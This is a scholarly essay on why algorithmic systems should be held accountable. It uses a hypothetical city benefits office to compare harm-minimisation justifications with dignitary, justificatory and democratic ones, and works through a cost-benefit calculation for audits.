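# Justifying algorithmic accountability: harm minimisation and its alternatives

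## What accountability is and what it takes to justify it

Algorithmic accountability means making people and organisations answer for the algorithmic systems they build or use. An algorithm is a sequence of steps a computer follows to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a mortgage, parole boards consult them on whom to release, and public agencies use them to look for benefit fraud. Over the past decade, researchers, campaigners and legislators have demanded that those responsible explain the systems, open them to inspection and pay when the systems go wrong. The usual argument for accountability is that it reduces harm. This is a good argument, but it matters in practice whether it is the only one, because a legislator who thinks accountability exists only to prevent harm has no reason to require it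 where a system works well.

### Actor, forum and consequences

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping word. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to report what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Citizens now call the authorities to account instead. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) tells this history and gives the definition from which most writing on algorithms starts, including, recently, *Follow the Norm* (2026). Bovens defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

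A city benefits office might decide 10,000 applications a year with a model, a program that has learned from past files to sort applicants by whether they qualify. The office is the actor, perhaps together with the firm that sold it the model. The forum might be the city council, a court, an ombudsman or an auditor. The conduct includes the choice to use a model at all, as well as each grant or refusal. The forum also needs a standard to judge by, such as the benefit rules or the law against discrimination. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, 2014) therefore treats the choice of standards as a separate question. The consequences could be a reversed refusal, a hostile council debate or an order to pay damages.

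Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanction", partly because many ombudsmen cannot impose one and partly because forums often approve of what they find. Accountability can therefore exist when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a club treasurer with spotless books still presents them to the members every year, and the members vote on them.

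The political scientist Staffan Lindberg defines accountability more narrowly. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) explains that he separates the right to punish an actor for withholding an account of its conduct from the right to punish it for the conduct itself, and that his definition includes only the first. Under this definition, a benefits office whose decisions were all correct could still be penalised for refusing to explain them.

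Publishing information is not enough for accountability on either definition. If the office only put the model's code on its website, nobody in particular would have to examine it, and nobody at the office would have to answer questions about it. Bovens regards such openness as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs information to work with.

People also use the word as praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, the quality of officials who act openly, fairly and responsively, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. In each two-year term between 2001 and 2006, members of the United States Congress used "accountability" as praise in the titles of 50 to 70 proposed bills, most of which hardly used the word again. A conscientious manager may have the virtue even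 in an office that nobody can question, and a careless one may lack it despite working under three inspectorates. Hardly anyone objects to the virtue, but the mechanism needs a justification because it takes money and staff time, and Bovens reports worries that close scrutiny makes officials rule-obsessed, or better at satisfying their inspectors than at serving the public.

Bovens describes accountability relations that already exist, but for algorithms many do not exist yet. Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, adapts his definition to that situation in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022). She treats accountability as a social practice, backed by sanctions, in which actors and forums share beliefs about who must explain what and act those beliefs out in public. The practice serves to constrain power. In a settled practice both sides accept the obligation,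 as when Volkswagen, its customers and its regulators all agreed that the company had to explain its apparently fraudulent emissions. In other cases they disagree. Johnson imagines residents who demand to know what chemicals a manufacturer releases into their water, and a manufacturer that replies that no law obliges it to tell them. She thinks the demand may be the beginning of a practice, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company is simply not accountable. Repeated demands, and even evasive replies, strengthen the expectation that somebody has to answer.

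This is a convincing description of how accountability comes about, but it does not show which demands deserve to succeed. If applicants ask the benefits office for reasons and the office replies that it owes them none, the history of similar demands won't settle who is right.

### What makes it algorithmic

Accountability is algorithmic when the actor must explain the design, use or output of an algorithmic system. Maranke Wieringa proposed a similar definition in a 2020 literature review, and *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* applies it to SyRI, a Dutch public-sector system that was the subject of a landmark court case. Wieringa also stresses that several actors share the obligation over the life of a system, a point that *Computer Says No* (2021) takes up. At the benefits office, they would include the engineers who trained the model, the official who bought it and the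 caseworker who signs the letters. Working out who contributed what is hard in any large organisation, a difficulty that Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands.

Johnson argues that the model itself cannot be an actor, because an algorithm has no beliefs or obligations, cannot explain itself under questioning and cannot face consequences. The point about explanation is now weaker, since language models produce explanations and respond to follow-up questions. The point about consequences has held up better, and *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which according to that paper cannot understand a sanction or learn from one. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats the question as open and sets out research on software that could take part in accountability relations. At the benefits office, there are people to ask whether or not the model can be an actor.

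Five mechanisms come up most often:

- In an audit, someone examines a system against a standard. The auditor may read the code, or may borrow a method that Kun (2025) describes in *Can AI be Accountable?* and submit pairs of near-identical cases that differ in one trait, such as ethnicity.
- A duty of explanation obliges the actor to tell the decision-subject, the person whom the decision concerns, how the system reached its result. European data protection law, as Johnson notes, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved".
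- An appeal lets the decision-subject put the case to someone with the power to change the outcome.
- In an impact assessment the actor sets out, usually before the system goes into use, whom it may affect and what the actor will do about it.
- Liability makes the actor pay for losses that the law lays at its door.

These accountability mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor or an appeal body can do little without records, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists the records to keep: the data used, the version of the model, the output for each input and what the human operators then decided. Impact assessment fits Bovens's definition awkwardly, because he treats accountability as something that follows the conduct in question. It qualifies once a forum can question the assessment and later hold the actor to it.

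### Why, to whom and in what form

A council that wants to make its benefits office accountable has to decide why it should do so, who may demand an account, and what form the account should take. Writers often treat an answer to one of these questions as if it settled the others.

Bovens and colleagues, following the political scientist Richard Mulgan, give two grounds for a right to demand an account. One is ownership: citizens may question officials who exercise power on their behalf. The other is that the actor's conduct affects someone's rights or interests. People whose loan applications are scored by a private lender with a similar model can appeal only to their affected interests, because the lender uses its own or its investors' money, nobody elected it, and a disappointed applicant can try elsewhere. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) bases the right on harm, so that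 people who have suffered it, or their representatives, belong in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, so that people with a common complaint have somewhere to take it.

None of this determines the reason for having the practice. Two councillors who care only about reducing harm might disagree about who should have the right to demand an account. One might give it to professional inspectors, reasoning that they find faults applicants miss, while the other might give it to applicants, who are often the first to notice that a decision about them rests on a wrong income figure.

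The form accountability takes is just as loosely tied to its purpose. In *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership found policies ranging from legally binding commitments to high-level principles and voluntary guidance. An audit of a sample of the 10,000 decisions might expose a pattern of mistakes without telling an individual applicant anything about her own case, whereas a letter of explanation would address her case without exposing the pattern. The purpose therefore narrows the choice of mechanism, and a good argument for accountability in general may not justify the particular duty proposed.

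### Effects and harms

Justifications for accountability differ in two ways. First, instrumental justifications are based on the effects of accountability, while non-instrumental ones are based on the actor owing an account, or on giving it being part of a just relation between the parties, whatever the effects. Second, either kind may or may not appeal to harm, meaning a setback to someone's interests. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of reason, and someone could offer any of them for making the benefits office or the lender accountable.

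| | Appeals to harm | Does not appeal to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | An audit catches wrongful refusals before applicants fall behind on their rent. | A published audit wins over borrowers who had distrusted automated lending. |
| **Non-instrumental** | The office owes an explanation to a man it wrongly refused, although it has since scrapped the model. | The office owes reasons to everyone subject to its decisions, even if the reasons change nothing. |

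Kun's argument belongs in the top left. Kun writes that users of AI need protection from a powerful and inscrutable tool, and that judgement and sanctions are ways to steer those responsible for it towards better behaviour. Much of the literature reasons this way, so "instrumental" and "about harm" can seem to mean the same thing.

The adoption argument shows that they are not. Johnson suggests that recent practical work on accountability arose partly because people recognised that the public might reject AI without it. This is an observation about motives, and Johnson gives no evidence that accountability does raise uptake, but the kind of reason is clear. Suppose the lender's model has never misjudged anyone, but customers still stay away. The lender hires an outside auditor, publishes the report and gains business. It valued the audit for its effect, which was to bring in more customers.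 One could reply that the interests of the people who stayed away still matter here, because they were missing out on good loans. But missing a gain is not obviously a setback, and the lender would have had the same commercial reason even if all of them had found equally good loans elsewhere.

Political philosophy provides a reason for accountability that depends on neither effects nor harm. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) traces the idea that an institution's legitimacy depends on whether it can be justified, following it through the work of John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas, T. M. Scanlon and Rainer Forst. Someone who applies this idea to the benefits office may hold that it owes applicants reasons as a condition of having power over them.

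### The harmless case

We can test whether such reasons have force of their own by asking whether the benefits office would still owe anyone an account if its model did no harm. Suppose the model makes no errors. Each of the 10,000 applicants gets the decision the rules require, as promptly as a careful caseworker would have reached it, and nobody ends up worse off than if that caseworker had decided. Some applicants are still refused, but any correct procedure would have refused them too.

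The case also requires that everybody knows the model is flawless and will stay so. Otherwise there would be a risk of harm, and an audit would be worth having in case there were mistakes nobody had noticed. In a real office, somebody would have to check the model before anyone could know this, and the checking would itself be a form of accountability. No city could therefore use this thought experiment as an excuse. It also leaves open whether silence would wrong the applicants by denying them something they are due, even without making them worse off.

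Kacianka and Pretschner look at the examples in Wieringa's review, including a system that checks whether people repay their debts and others that search for fraudulent benefit claims. They observe that each system does something that some people cannot know or understand and might find objectionable. People can object on those grounds even when a system works perfectly.

If the office does owe an account in the harmless case, then preventing or repairing harm is not the only reason for accountability. The test doesn't show how strong the other reasons are. A reason that survives it might justify a short statement on request but fall far short of justifying half an hour spent explaining each of 10,000 decisions a year, which would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time posts. A reason that survives the test may also be instrumental. For example, a lender with a flawless model would still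 want customers to trust the model. And a reason that disappears when there is no harm, as blame for an injury might, could still be strong where somebody has been hurt.

A sceptic may also distrust the intuition that the flawless office still owes applicants something. People have learned from experience that unexplained decisions often conceal mistakes, and the intuition could come from applying that lesson out of habit where there are no mistakes to find. This objection is fair, so the intuition is not enough to support the argument. Anyone who thinks the office owes an account has to say what applicants would lack without one, and why that matters when every decision is correct.

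## The justifications found in the literature

Scholars have offered several reasons why an office like this one might owe an account, and a few have sorted those reasons into lists. Some lists concern algorithms, while others come from older research on governments, companies and international bodies. Their authors use different terms, and sometimes the same term for different things, so it takes some work to see where they agree.

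### Lists drawn up for algorithms

*Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019), a law review article, gives the clearest list of the concerns behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. It discusses the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and identifies three kinds of concern. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about human dignity and autonomy. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate.

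According to *Binary Governance*, the instrumental rationale is dominant. Its proponents want to correct faults across a whole system, so they often favour technical requirements before launch, audits and oversight boards. Kaminski complains that a growing literature ignores or glosses over the other two concerns, and thinks algorithms are hard to govern partly because people disagree about why to regulate them. She uses "instrumental" narrowly, to mean preventing bad outcomes. The lender's wish to attract customers with an audit would fit none of her three categories.

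The dignitary concern comes in several versions. One, which Kaminski calls largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a person treats that person as an object. Another is an objection to judging people by correlations. If the benefits office's model scores a woman by the records of others with similar addresses and work histories, the office has arguably not considered her as an individual. A third is that profiling can threaten autonomy, because it can narrow the choices people see, and people who don't know how or why someone is targeting them are open to manipulation. Kaminski connects this worry with the indignation over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that targeted American voters before the 2016 election.

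These versions would require different things of the benefits office. A letter about the woman's own circumstances might partly answer the complaint about correlations, but no letter would satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide such matters, because that person wants a human caseworker. Kaminski classifies reasons to regulate, and some of them are reasons to restrict automation rather than to make anybody explain it.

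Kaminski links the justificatory concern to the rule of law. Human decision-makers can consider facts that the rules did not anticipate. In her example, a driver is speeding to the hospital, and a machine might not account for the importance of the destination. Both this concern and the dignitary one lead her to favour individual rights alongside oversight of the system as a whole, since she holds that no single regulatory approach serves all three rationales.

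Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, starts from a different complaint, that people treat accountability as good without making clear what it is supposed to do or how. Donia reviewed the academic literature using ideas from critical data studies and from science and technology studies, fields that examine how technology and social arrangements shape each other. Donia distinguishes five "normative logics" (accountability as verification, representation, social licence, fiduciary duty and legal compliance) and pays particular attention to how much power to act each logic attributes to the people involved.

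The benefits office example illustrates the labels in their ordinary senses. Verification would mean checking that the model does what the office claims. Representation would give applicants someone to speak for them when the office makes decisions about the model. Social licence is the public's informal acceptance of an activity, which the office could lose without breaking any law. A fiduciary duty is the duty of someone entrusted with another person's affairs, such as a trustee, to act in that person's interest. Legal compliance would mean following the statutes that apply to the office.

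Donia later repeated the exercise for health care in *Algorithmic accountabilities and health systems* (2025), this time including grey literature, meaning reports and guidance published outside academic journals. Two of the five labels changed. "Representation" became "participation", which suggests that patients take part themselves rather than having others speak for them. "Legal compliance" became "compliance", which can also cover professional codes and technical standards. The list therefore held up fairly well on a wider body of writing, although the same researcher drew up both versions.

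### Lists drawn up for governments and other organisations

Research on public administration has older lists of justifications for accountability. Bovens remarks that writers on accountability tend to gloss over its purpose, and he reconstructs three purposes that recur in the literature, mostly implicitly.

In his democratic perspective, accountability gives citizens control over those who hold public office. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand the drafting and enforcement of laws to ministers, who rely on thousands of public servants. Each group holds the next to account. An accountability arrangement succeeds if elected bodies can use it to monitor the executive and make it change course. At the benefits office, the council would have to learn enough about the model to be able to order a different one.

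The constitutional perspective comes from Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, who feared concentrated power. Courts and audit offices act as a counterweight to that power, and an accountability arrangement is judged by whether it curbs abuse. An arrangement in which the auditor could not obtain an office's records would fail this test. From the learning perspective, accountability makes government more effective. The prospect of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and because the process is public, other offices can learn from one office's mistakes.

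An accountability arrangement may do well from one perspective and badly from another. Judges who review legislation, for example, check abuse but also limit what elected representatives can do. Bovens adds two indirect benefits that he does not turn into tests. Accountability may strengthen public confidence in government, and after a disaster it may bring catharsis, because an inquiry lets victims voice their grievances and those responsible explain themselves.

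Akbik and Dawson, in *From Procedural to Substantive Accountability in EMU Governance*, ask what accountability is good for. They write about the economic and monetary union behind the euro, but their answer draws on law, public administration and political theory and applies elsewhere too. They name four goods: openness, non-arbitrariness, effectiveness and publicness. Heidelberg, in *Reconsidering the Good of Improving Accountability*, explains non-arbitrariness as procedural limits on discretion, effectiveness as measured performance, and publicness as ensuring that officials act in the public interest. He himself doubts the whole enterprise. He thinks that modern accountability is valuable only as a means to some goal, and that in practice it strengthens experts at the public's expense.

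The four goods also apply to private firms. Dawson (2023), in *The accountability of non-governmental actors in the digital sphere*, finds that demands for digital accountability often concern a shortage of one or more of these goods. He thinks the goods give citizens a basis for contesting legal digital decisions. For example, borrowers could complain that a lender is secretive about its scoring model, even if the model is legal.

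A broader range of organisations concerns Steets (2010), in *Why Organisations Ought to be Accountable*, who reviews writing on global governance and on policy partnerships between organisations. She sorts the arguments into three groups:

- Consequentialist arguments appeal to good effects, most often effectiveness. Some authors say that accountability brings in the people whom a decision affects, so that officials decide with better information. Others say that it builds trust, which makes dealings cheaper, or that people comply more willingly with an institution they regard as legitimate.
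- Stakeholder arguments start from an organisation's power over people's lives. The management theorist R. Edward Freeman draws on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. He concludes that everyone with a stake in a firm must have a part in setting its direction.
- Democratic arguments start from self-rule. Decisions have moved from national governments, which voters can dismiss, to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which they cannot. Those bodies should therefore answer to the people they govern.

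Steets finds all three wanting, partly because none explains which organisations owe which kind of account, and she bases her own argument on delegation.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

*Designing for Accountable Agents*, a recent survey across several disciplines, mostly confirms the older lists. It finds that writers see control as the main purpose of accountability and also mention learning, trust and the spread of norms. The survey also includes professional standards, which are a special case of preventing harm. A professional association receives a monopoly on practice and in return polices its members' competence, which protects the public from people unfit to practise.

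The same survey adds that giving an account allows the actor to point to mitigating circumstances. The other lists leave this benefit out because they consider only what the forum or the public gains. For example, a caseworker who wrongly refused an application because the tax authority had supplied the wrong income figure can say so at a hearing before anyone disciplines her.

A more important omission is justice for people who have been harmed. The idea is much older than AI, but neither Kaminski nor Bovens gives it a category of its own. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) asks what counts as AI safety research if the aim of that research is to reduce harm. It allows that accountability might help reduce harm, but classes accountability proposals as primarily aimed at justice for people whom AI systems have harmed. This kind of justice responds to a past injury, so a victim could claim it even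 if nothing similar would ever happen again.

The paper's reading of the field seems to conflict with Kaminski's, since she takes prevention to be the dominant aim, but both could be accurate because they describe different things. Kaminski describes the reasons people give for regulating algorithmic decisions, including reasons for technical requirements before a system goes into use. *What Is AI Safety?* describes proposals for accountability, which more often concern what happens after something has gone wrong.

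*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) comes close to the harmless case. It describes a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the people concerned have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. The paper calls such a system safe in a narrow sense but lacking in legitimacy. It argues that explanation, human review and recourse show where authority lies, expose assumptions and keep decisions open to revision, so even much more reliable AI would need them. This is Kaminski's justificatory concern applied to more reliable systems. The paper also warns that people in institutions may lose the habit of questioning and explaining decisions if AI leaves them too few occasions to do so.

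### Where the lists coincide

The table groups the categories by the reason behind them. A dash means that a list has no category based mainly on that reason.

| Reason for accountability | Kaminski | Donia | Bovens | Akbik and Dawson | Steets | Appeals to harm? | Instrumental? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent error, bias and abuse | Instrumental | – | Constitutional | – | – | Yes | Yes |
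| Make institutions work better | – | – | Learning | Effectiveness | Consequentialist | Not always | Yes |
| Win trust and cooperation | – | Social licence | Legitimacy (indirect) | – | Consequentialist | No | Yes |
| Bring closure after a disaster | – | – | Catharsis (indirect) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Do justice to people whom a system has harmed | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| Tie power to the people it should serve | – | Fiduciary duty | Democratic | Publicness | Democratic | No | Varies |
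| Respect the people whom decisions affect | Dignitary | – | – | – | Stakeholder | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Keep decisions on proper grounds | Justificatory | – | – | Non-arbitrariness | – | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| None stated (the category names a method) | – | Verification; representation or participation; compliance | – | Openness | – | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |

The lists overlap most on the justification that accountability makes institutions work better. Bovens's category of learning, Akbik and Dawson's effectiveness and much of Steets's consequentialist group are nearly the same idea. Such improvements need not prevent harm. The benefits office could learn to make decisions in two days instead of three, even if the three-day wait had harmed nobody.

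Several categories are harder to classify. Those about tying power to the people it should serve share a subject but belong to different kinds of justification. Popular control and publicness are instrumental, because Bovens judges popular control by what it enables elected bodies to do, and publicness concerns what officials end up doing. But a trustee owes the beneficiary an account even if it changes nothing, and the democratic arguments that Steets describes appeal to a right of self-rule. Someone who says that the benefits office is accountable "because it acts for the public" could therefore mean either that accountability keeps the office serving the public or that the office owes the public an account whatever the effect.

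Kaminski's dignitary concern also includes both harm-based and other justifications. It objects to a machine treating people as objects, regardless of any further effect, and to manipulation, on the grounds that secret profiling will lead people into choices that are not their own, which many would call a harm. Non-arbitrariness is similar, because officials' discretion may be limited to prevent abuse or because nobody should be subject to another person's whim.

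Kaminski treats error and bias as central, but none of the three general lists makes them a separate category. In those lists, harm is most prominent in Bovens's constitutional perspective, which is about abuse of power, and in his remarks on catharsis. The emphasis on harm may therefore be more typical of writing about algorithms than of writing about accountability in general. This may be partly because, as Donia observes, people often notice algorithms only when they fail.

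### Purposes and methods

Some of these categories name a purpose and others only a method. Preventing error is a purpose, because anyone who thinks wrongful refusals are bad can see why it matters. Verification is a method. If an auditor confirms that the benefits office's model matches its written specification, one can still ask why that matters. The council might want to catch mistakes, reassure the public or confirm that the office has followed its instructions, and the auditor would check something different for each purpose. To catch mistakes, she would compare decisions with the benefit rules, because the specification itself may be faulty.

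Donia's list mixes the two because it covers both what accountability is supposed to do and how it is supposed to do it. Representation and participation concern who takes part. Some people value having a say for its own sake and others because it leads to better decisions, and the terms cover both reasons. Akbik and Dawson similarly include openness among their goods, but a council could publish its model to deter abuse, to build trust or because it thinks citizens are entitled to see it.

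One method can also serve several purposes. *Binary Governance* argues that the GDPR's rights to information serve both dignitary and justificatory ends. Because the regulation provides little accountability to the wider public, Kaminski thinks these rights will also have to help expose faults in whole systems. To do that, journalists and campaign groups would need to collect the disclosures made to many people and piece together a pattern, which she expects to be slow and expensive.

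A method of accountability can also distract from its purpose. Akbik and Dawson distinguish procedural accountability, which concerns how officials reached a decision, from substantive accountability, which concerns whether the decision was a good one. Either kind can serve any of their four goods. Procedural accountability is clearer and takes fewer resources, and they conclude that it dominates in the governance of the euro, where it draws attention away from the policies and their effects. The same could happen at the benefits office if inspectors confirmed that a caseworker had signed every letter but never checked whether the refusals were right.

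Legal compliance gives the office a reason to hold an annual audit once a statute requires one, whatever its managers think of audits. But legislators still deciding whether to pass that statute cannot appeal to compliance with it, so they need a further reason from among the purposes in the table.

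## Harm minimisation as a justification

The usual reason for accountability is to prevent harm. Whether this reason justifies an audit or an appeal depends on what counts as harm and how much of it the audit or appeal prevents.

### What counts as harm

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that most articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm". Those that do usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to an interest. People have an interest in anything whose condition makes them better or worse off, such as their bodies or their surroundings. Feinberg distinguishes harms from hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but do not impede an interest. A benefits office that wrongly refuses an applicant £1,500 harms her, while one that only upsets her with a coldly worded letter causes a hurt.

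Feinberg's account is comparative. We determine whether an event harmed someone by asking how she would have fared without it. The applicant would have had £1,500 more with a correct decision, and that difference is the size of the harm.

The comparison gives an odd result if something else would have gone wrong anyway. Suppose the model wrongly refuses a woman, but a caseworker would otherwise have lost her file, which would have cost her the same money. She would have been no better off without the error, so on this account it did not harm her. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Diberardino and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which an injury prevents a greater one and therefore does not count as a harm. Some philosophers avoid the problem by dropping the comparison and holding that an event harms people if it puts them in a bad state, or if it takes certain basic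 goods from them. On the first of these views, the error harms the woman if it leaves her unable to pay her rent, even if the caseworker would otherwise have lost her file.

Whether a model counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. An office that replaced careless caseworkers with an equally unreliable model could claim that the model harmed nobody, since applicants had fared just as badly before. The harmless case rules out this excuse because its baseline is a careful caseworker. But the applicants may never have had a careful caseworker, so measuring harm against that baseline depends on a judgement about the treatment they were entitled to.

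People can also have an interest in almost anything, including knowing how others make decisions about them, so one could redescribe every value as the avoidance of some harm. The argument from harm is clearest and easiest to test when "harm" means ordinary losses, such as the loss of money, health, liberty or a job.

### Harms that are not wrongs, and wrongs that are not harms

Diberardino and colleagues argue that writers on algorithms regularly confuse harming people with wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. Even writers who cite Feinberg do this, although he kept the two apart. An earthquake harms people but cannot wrong them. If a company has good reason to cut jobs and its software justifiably picks out one employee, the company may harm that employee badly without wronging him. A medical system that correctly predicts the best radiation dose for a tumour also causes physical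 harm without wronging the patient.

Wrongs without harm are less familiar. In an example that Diberardino and colleagues adapt, a qualified woman applies to two companies. The first company's algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected class, such as an ethnic minority. The second company offers her a job, which she gladly accepts. She dislikes the first company and would have turned down an offer from it, so the rejection leaves her no worse off, but the company has still discriminated against her.

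The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives a purer example. While a homeowner is out, a stranger lets himself in without damaging the lock, spreads his own sheets over hers, naps in her bed and leaves no trace. She is no worse off and may never find out. He has still wronged her, because he had no right to decide who uses her house.

Feinberg thought that harmless wrongs were rare, and one well-known algorithmic failure fits this view. A large hospital system decided which patients should receive extra care using software, which used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. This put Black patients at a disadvantage, and the hospital system both harmed and wronged those who missed out. Diberardino and colleagues add, more contentiously, that it wronged the white patients, although they gained from the mistake.

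Suppose the first company had discriminated against 50 people who all found better jobs elsewhere. A council that cared only about harm would have no reason to demand an explanation on their behalf. It could only worry that the next applicant might be less lucky. It would also take an unavoidable error exactly as seriously as a negligent one that did the same amount of harm. Diberardino and colleagues think that considering only harm understates what companies must do, because a person whom a company has wronged has a claim against it, whereas a harm does not always oblige anyone to make amends.

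### From harm to accountability

Applied to the benefits office, the argument from harm has four steps:

1. Wrongful refusals set back applicants' interests.
2. If the office has to answer for them, the damage will be smaller.
3. The reduction is worth more than it costs.
4. No cheaper measure would reduce the damage as much.

The second step rests on four effects of accountability, which are that it deters carelessness, exposes errors, teaches institutions and compensates victims.

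Deterrence was central for Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* began much of this debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, she regards accountability as a value and a practice aimed at preventing harm and risk. People who expect to answer for a system's failures have a strong incentive to make it reliable. Nissenbaum wanted someone to answer for lost time and inconvenience as well as for grave injuries. She also saw accountability as a starting point for just punishment, but that justification rests on what wrongdoers deserve, whether or not punishing them prevents harm.

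Nissenbaum feared that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused a failure. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues applied this analysis to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They keep her view that people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm caused by their faulty conduct. They argue that machine learning has strengthened the excuse about bugs, because statistical methods normally produce some errors. If engineers promise that a system will classify 94% of skin tumours correctly, and it does, they can describe each missed cancer as expected. Cooper and colleagues reply that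 the error rate itself results from human decisions, which somebody can be asked to justify.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows why errors should be exposed early. Over two years in the 1980s it gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes, including software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate investigation of accident reports. One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most irrelevant to safety, that she tended to ignore them. If somebody with the power to withdraw the machine had demanded a full explanation of the first overdose, some of the later patients might have escaped injury. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, but an investigator could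 have stopped the machine without settling who was to blame.

Institutions can also learn from a failure without punishing anyone. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll 2020) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which a software fault destroyed on its first flight in 1996. Nobody had to take direct responsibility, but an inquiry board examined the failure and software engineers learned from it. If a benefits office corrected its model without telling anyone, other offices could not learn from the mistake.

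Compensation comes too late to prevent a loss, but it reduces what the victim has to bear. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* recommends strict liability for a range of harms that many people contributed to. Under strict liability, an actor pays for the damage even if nobody can show that the actor was at fault. The paper argues that victims would no longer have to bear their losses as bad luck, and that whoever was best placed to prevent the damage would take extraordinary care.

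*Opening the sources of accountability*, an article in the journal *First Monday*, rejects strict liability for software as unjust. It separates coding mistakes, which a careful review can catch, from failures in conditions that the designers did not foresee. For example, an American missile warning system once identified radar reflections from the rising moon as a Soviet attack. The article argues that there is little point in blaming the system's engineers. This objection is strong if liability is a form of blame, but weaker if the only aim is to reduce harm, because the threat of having to pay might have persuaded the engineers to test the system under a wider range of conditions.

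The four effects can also work against one another. Companies can be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew about or could have foreseen, and *A relationship and not a thing* points out that this gives them a reason not to investigate. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous, hid what they knew and paid for skewed research. A penalty meant to deter carelessness may therefore make errors harder to find. Compensation is also uncertain, because American courts often do not recognise the harms algorithms cause.

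### When an audit is worth its cost

The third step of the argument, that the reduction in harm is worth the cost, needs numbers. Suppose that 2% of the office's 10,000 decisions a year are wrongful refusals, and that each one costs the applicant £1,500. The 200 applicants affected would lose £300,000 in total. An audit that enabled the office to halve these errors would save applicants £150,000, so it would be worth having if it cost £100,000.

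The calculation changes as the model improves:

| Share of decisions that are wrongful refusals | People wrongly refused | Total loss | Saved by the audit | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | £300,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 |
| 1.33% | 133 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| 0.2% | 20 | £30,000 | £15,000 | –£85,000 |
| 0% | 0 | £0 | £0 | –£100,000 |

More generally, an audit reduces harm by more than it costs if

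N × e × L × r > C

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, L the average loss per error, r the share of errors that the audit removes and C its cost. With the figures above, the two sides are equal at an error rate of about 1.33%. Below that rate, the council could do more good by spending the £100,000 on something else. In the harmless case e is zero, and the argument from harm would not justify an audit that cost a single pound.

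The cost, C, should include more than the auditor's fee. Steets notes that strict accountability can also make an organisation less flexible and less willing to take risks. However, £1,500 may underestimate the loss. If one wrongful refusal in 50 also led to an eviction that cost the family £50,000, the average loss would rise to £2,500 and the audit would be worth its cost at any error rate above 0.8%.

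The council would not know the error rate in advance. Suppose the office claims a rate of 0.2% and the council suspects that it is 2%. On these numbers, the council would have to be at least 63% sure that the higher rate was correct before the full audit was worth buying. It could start with a cheaper check of 500 randomly chosen decisions. The examiner would expect to find about ten wrongful refusals if the rate were 2%, and about one if it were 0.2%. The argument from harm therefore supports some checking even of systems that appear to work well, as long as there is a serious chance that they do not.

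The calculation also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. At an error rate of 0.2%, 20 people a year still lose money that the rules entitle them to. Telling them that their total loss was too small to be worth investigating would be very close to the excuse about expected errors that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* criticises. Someone who cares about harm can reply that the council might prevent much greater losses by spending the £100,000 elsewhere, for instance on housing repairs. That is a good reason to spend the money on repairs, but the 20 people still want to know why the office refused them.

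### Does accountability change conduct?

The figures above assume that an audit halves the errors. Research on how people behave when they have to justify themselves gives some support, with important qualifications, to the idea that accountability improves decisions.

In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more careful only under certain conditions. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and how people reach their judgements, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to adopt the audience's opinion if they know it, and to look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves.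 A caseworker is therefore more likely to take care if she knows that an inspector will pick files at random and ask how she handled them than if she has to defend a refusal months later.

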